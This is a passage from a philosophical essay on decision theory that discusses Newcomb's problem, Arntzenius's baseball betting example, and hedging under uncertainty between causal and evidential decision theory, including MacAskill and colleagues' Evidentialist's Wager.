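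The Binding Principle would in any case be an awkward defense for causal theorists. In Arntzenius's baseball example, one team has a 90% chance of winning each of ten games. A bet on that team gains $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the other team gains $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor only whether she will win. An evidential theorist always bets on the weaker team, because if told she will win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if told she will lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. She can expect to lose $7 over the ten games. A causal theorist always bets on the stronger team and can expect to gain $7.

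The Binding Principle lets an evidential theorist dismiss this loss, because she would have bound herself beforehand to back the stronger team. A causal theorist would find it harder to dismiss her smaller winnings in Newcomb's problem this way. If the predictor made its forecast before she was born, no contract she could sign would influence it, so she would take both boxes even if she could bind herself.

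### Uncertainty about which rule is correct

An agent might also be uncertain about which decision rule is correct. She could have a credence of, say, 0.9 in causal decision theory and 0.1 in evidential decision theory, and evidence could change these credences.

Observing the payoffs in Newcomb's problem would not much help an agent decide which of the two theories is correct. The payoffs are equally probable whichever theory is correct, so observing them does not change her credences in the theories. Everitt and colleagues propose judging agents by whether they end up with the most utility. Someone who accepts that standard may regard the payoffs as a reason to take one box, but her reason then depends on the standard as well as on the payoffs.

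Testimony could have more effect. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, describes an imaginary book from the year 10,000 that reports which theory our descendants found to be correct. Suppose the agent thinks such a book would name the correct theory 95% of the time. If it names the evidential theory, her credence in that theory should rise from 0.1 to (0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.68.

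To act on these credences, she needs some way to combine the advice of the two theories. MacAskill and colleagues argue that she should hedge, which means giving weight to how much is at stake according to each. In their main example, the transparent box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and the opaque box holds ten doses or none. The predictor is right 99% of the time. Counting each life saved as 1,

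- evidential advantage of taking one box: 0.99 × 10 − (0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1) = 8.8
- causal advantage of taking both boxes: 1

Both figures use the same values for outcomes, because the theories disagree only about which probabilities to use. If she weights each theory's advantage by her credence in that theory, she should take one box when her credence in the evidential theory is above 1/9.8, or about 0.10. A person who thinks causal decision theory is much more likely to be correct may therefore have to act against it.

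In the argument known as the *Evidentialist's Wager*, this threshold falls if many similar agents face similar choices elsewhere or in the future, and she cares about the people they could save. Her taking one box is evidence that the others will too, which raises the evidential stakes. She doesn't influence those agents, so the causal stakes stay at 1. Even with a credence of only 0.01 in the evidential theory, she should take one box if these correlations multiply its stakes by 11.25. This would happen if there were 1,025 such agents and her taking one box was evidence that raised the probability of each doing the same by one percentage point.

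The argument depends on how the agent's choice correlates with other people's choices. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' cases, the agent's evil twin will make the same choice and give his winnings to a harmful cause, which lowers the evidential stakes. They think such cases are rare, given how many people may exist in the future.

They support hedging with a case in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. Causal decision theory is indifferent between taking only the opaque box and taking both, while evidential decision theory strongly favors taking only the opaque box. Someone with a credence of 0.9 in causal decision theory would, by that theory, lose nothing by taking only the opaque box, and seemingly ought to do so, but causal decision theory alone can't explain why.

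Hedging also explains why she might pay for the book. Suppose it costs $5 and is never wrong, and her credence in the evidential theory is 0.1. Without the book she would take both boxes, since 0.1 × 8.8 is slightly less than 0.9 × 1. With it, she would change her choice if the evidential theory were true, so the book is worth 0.1 × 8.8 = 0.88 of a life to her. Yet under either theory alone she should not buy it, because the theory already recommends a choice and the $5 would be wasted.

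A serious difficulty is that hedging is itself a decision rule, and she can be uncertain about it too. A rival rule, *My Favourite Theory*, is to follow whichever theory one thinks most likely. Under this rule, with a credence of 0.01 in the evidential theory, she would take both boxes however high the evidential stakes are. If she is unsure which of the two rules to use, she needs a third-level rule to weigh them, and she can be uncertain about that one as well. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of their argument that it has a solution.

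So evidence can move the agent from two-boxing to one-boxing by shifting her credences between theories, but only while she holds the higher-level rule fixed. The patient who stopped taking the drug because she had learned more about it also kept her rule fixed.

Someone may also be persuaded to change her decision rule without consulting a higher-level rule. She may read an argument for the evidential theory, find it convincing and start taking one box. Conditionalization is a poor model of this, because a good argument may contain no new facts. It may only show her what follows from things she already believed, and the standard theory assumes that her credences reflected that from the start.

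A causal theorist may also seek out an argument for reasons unrelated to its quality. If she expects a predictor to examine her tomorrow, she has reason to read the most persuasive defense of one-boxing tonight, even if she thinks it is unsound, because being convinced by it would lead the predictor to put a million dollars in the box. After the examination, she has reason not to read it, since being convinced would then cost her $1,000.
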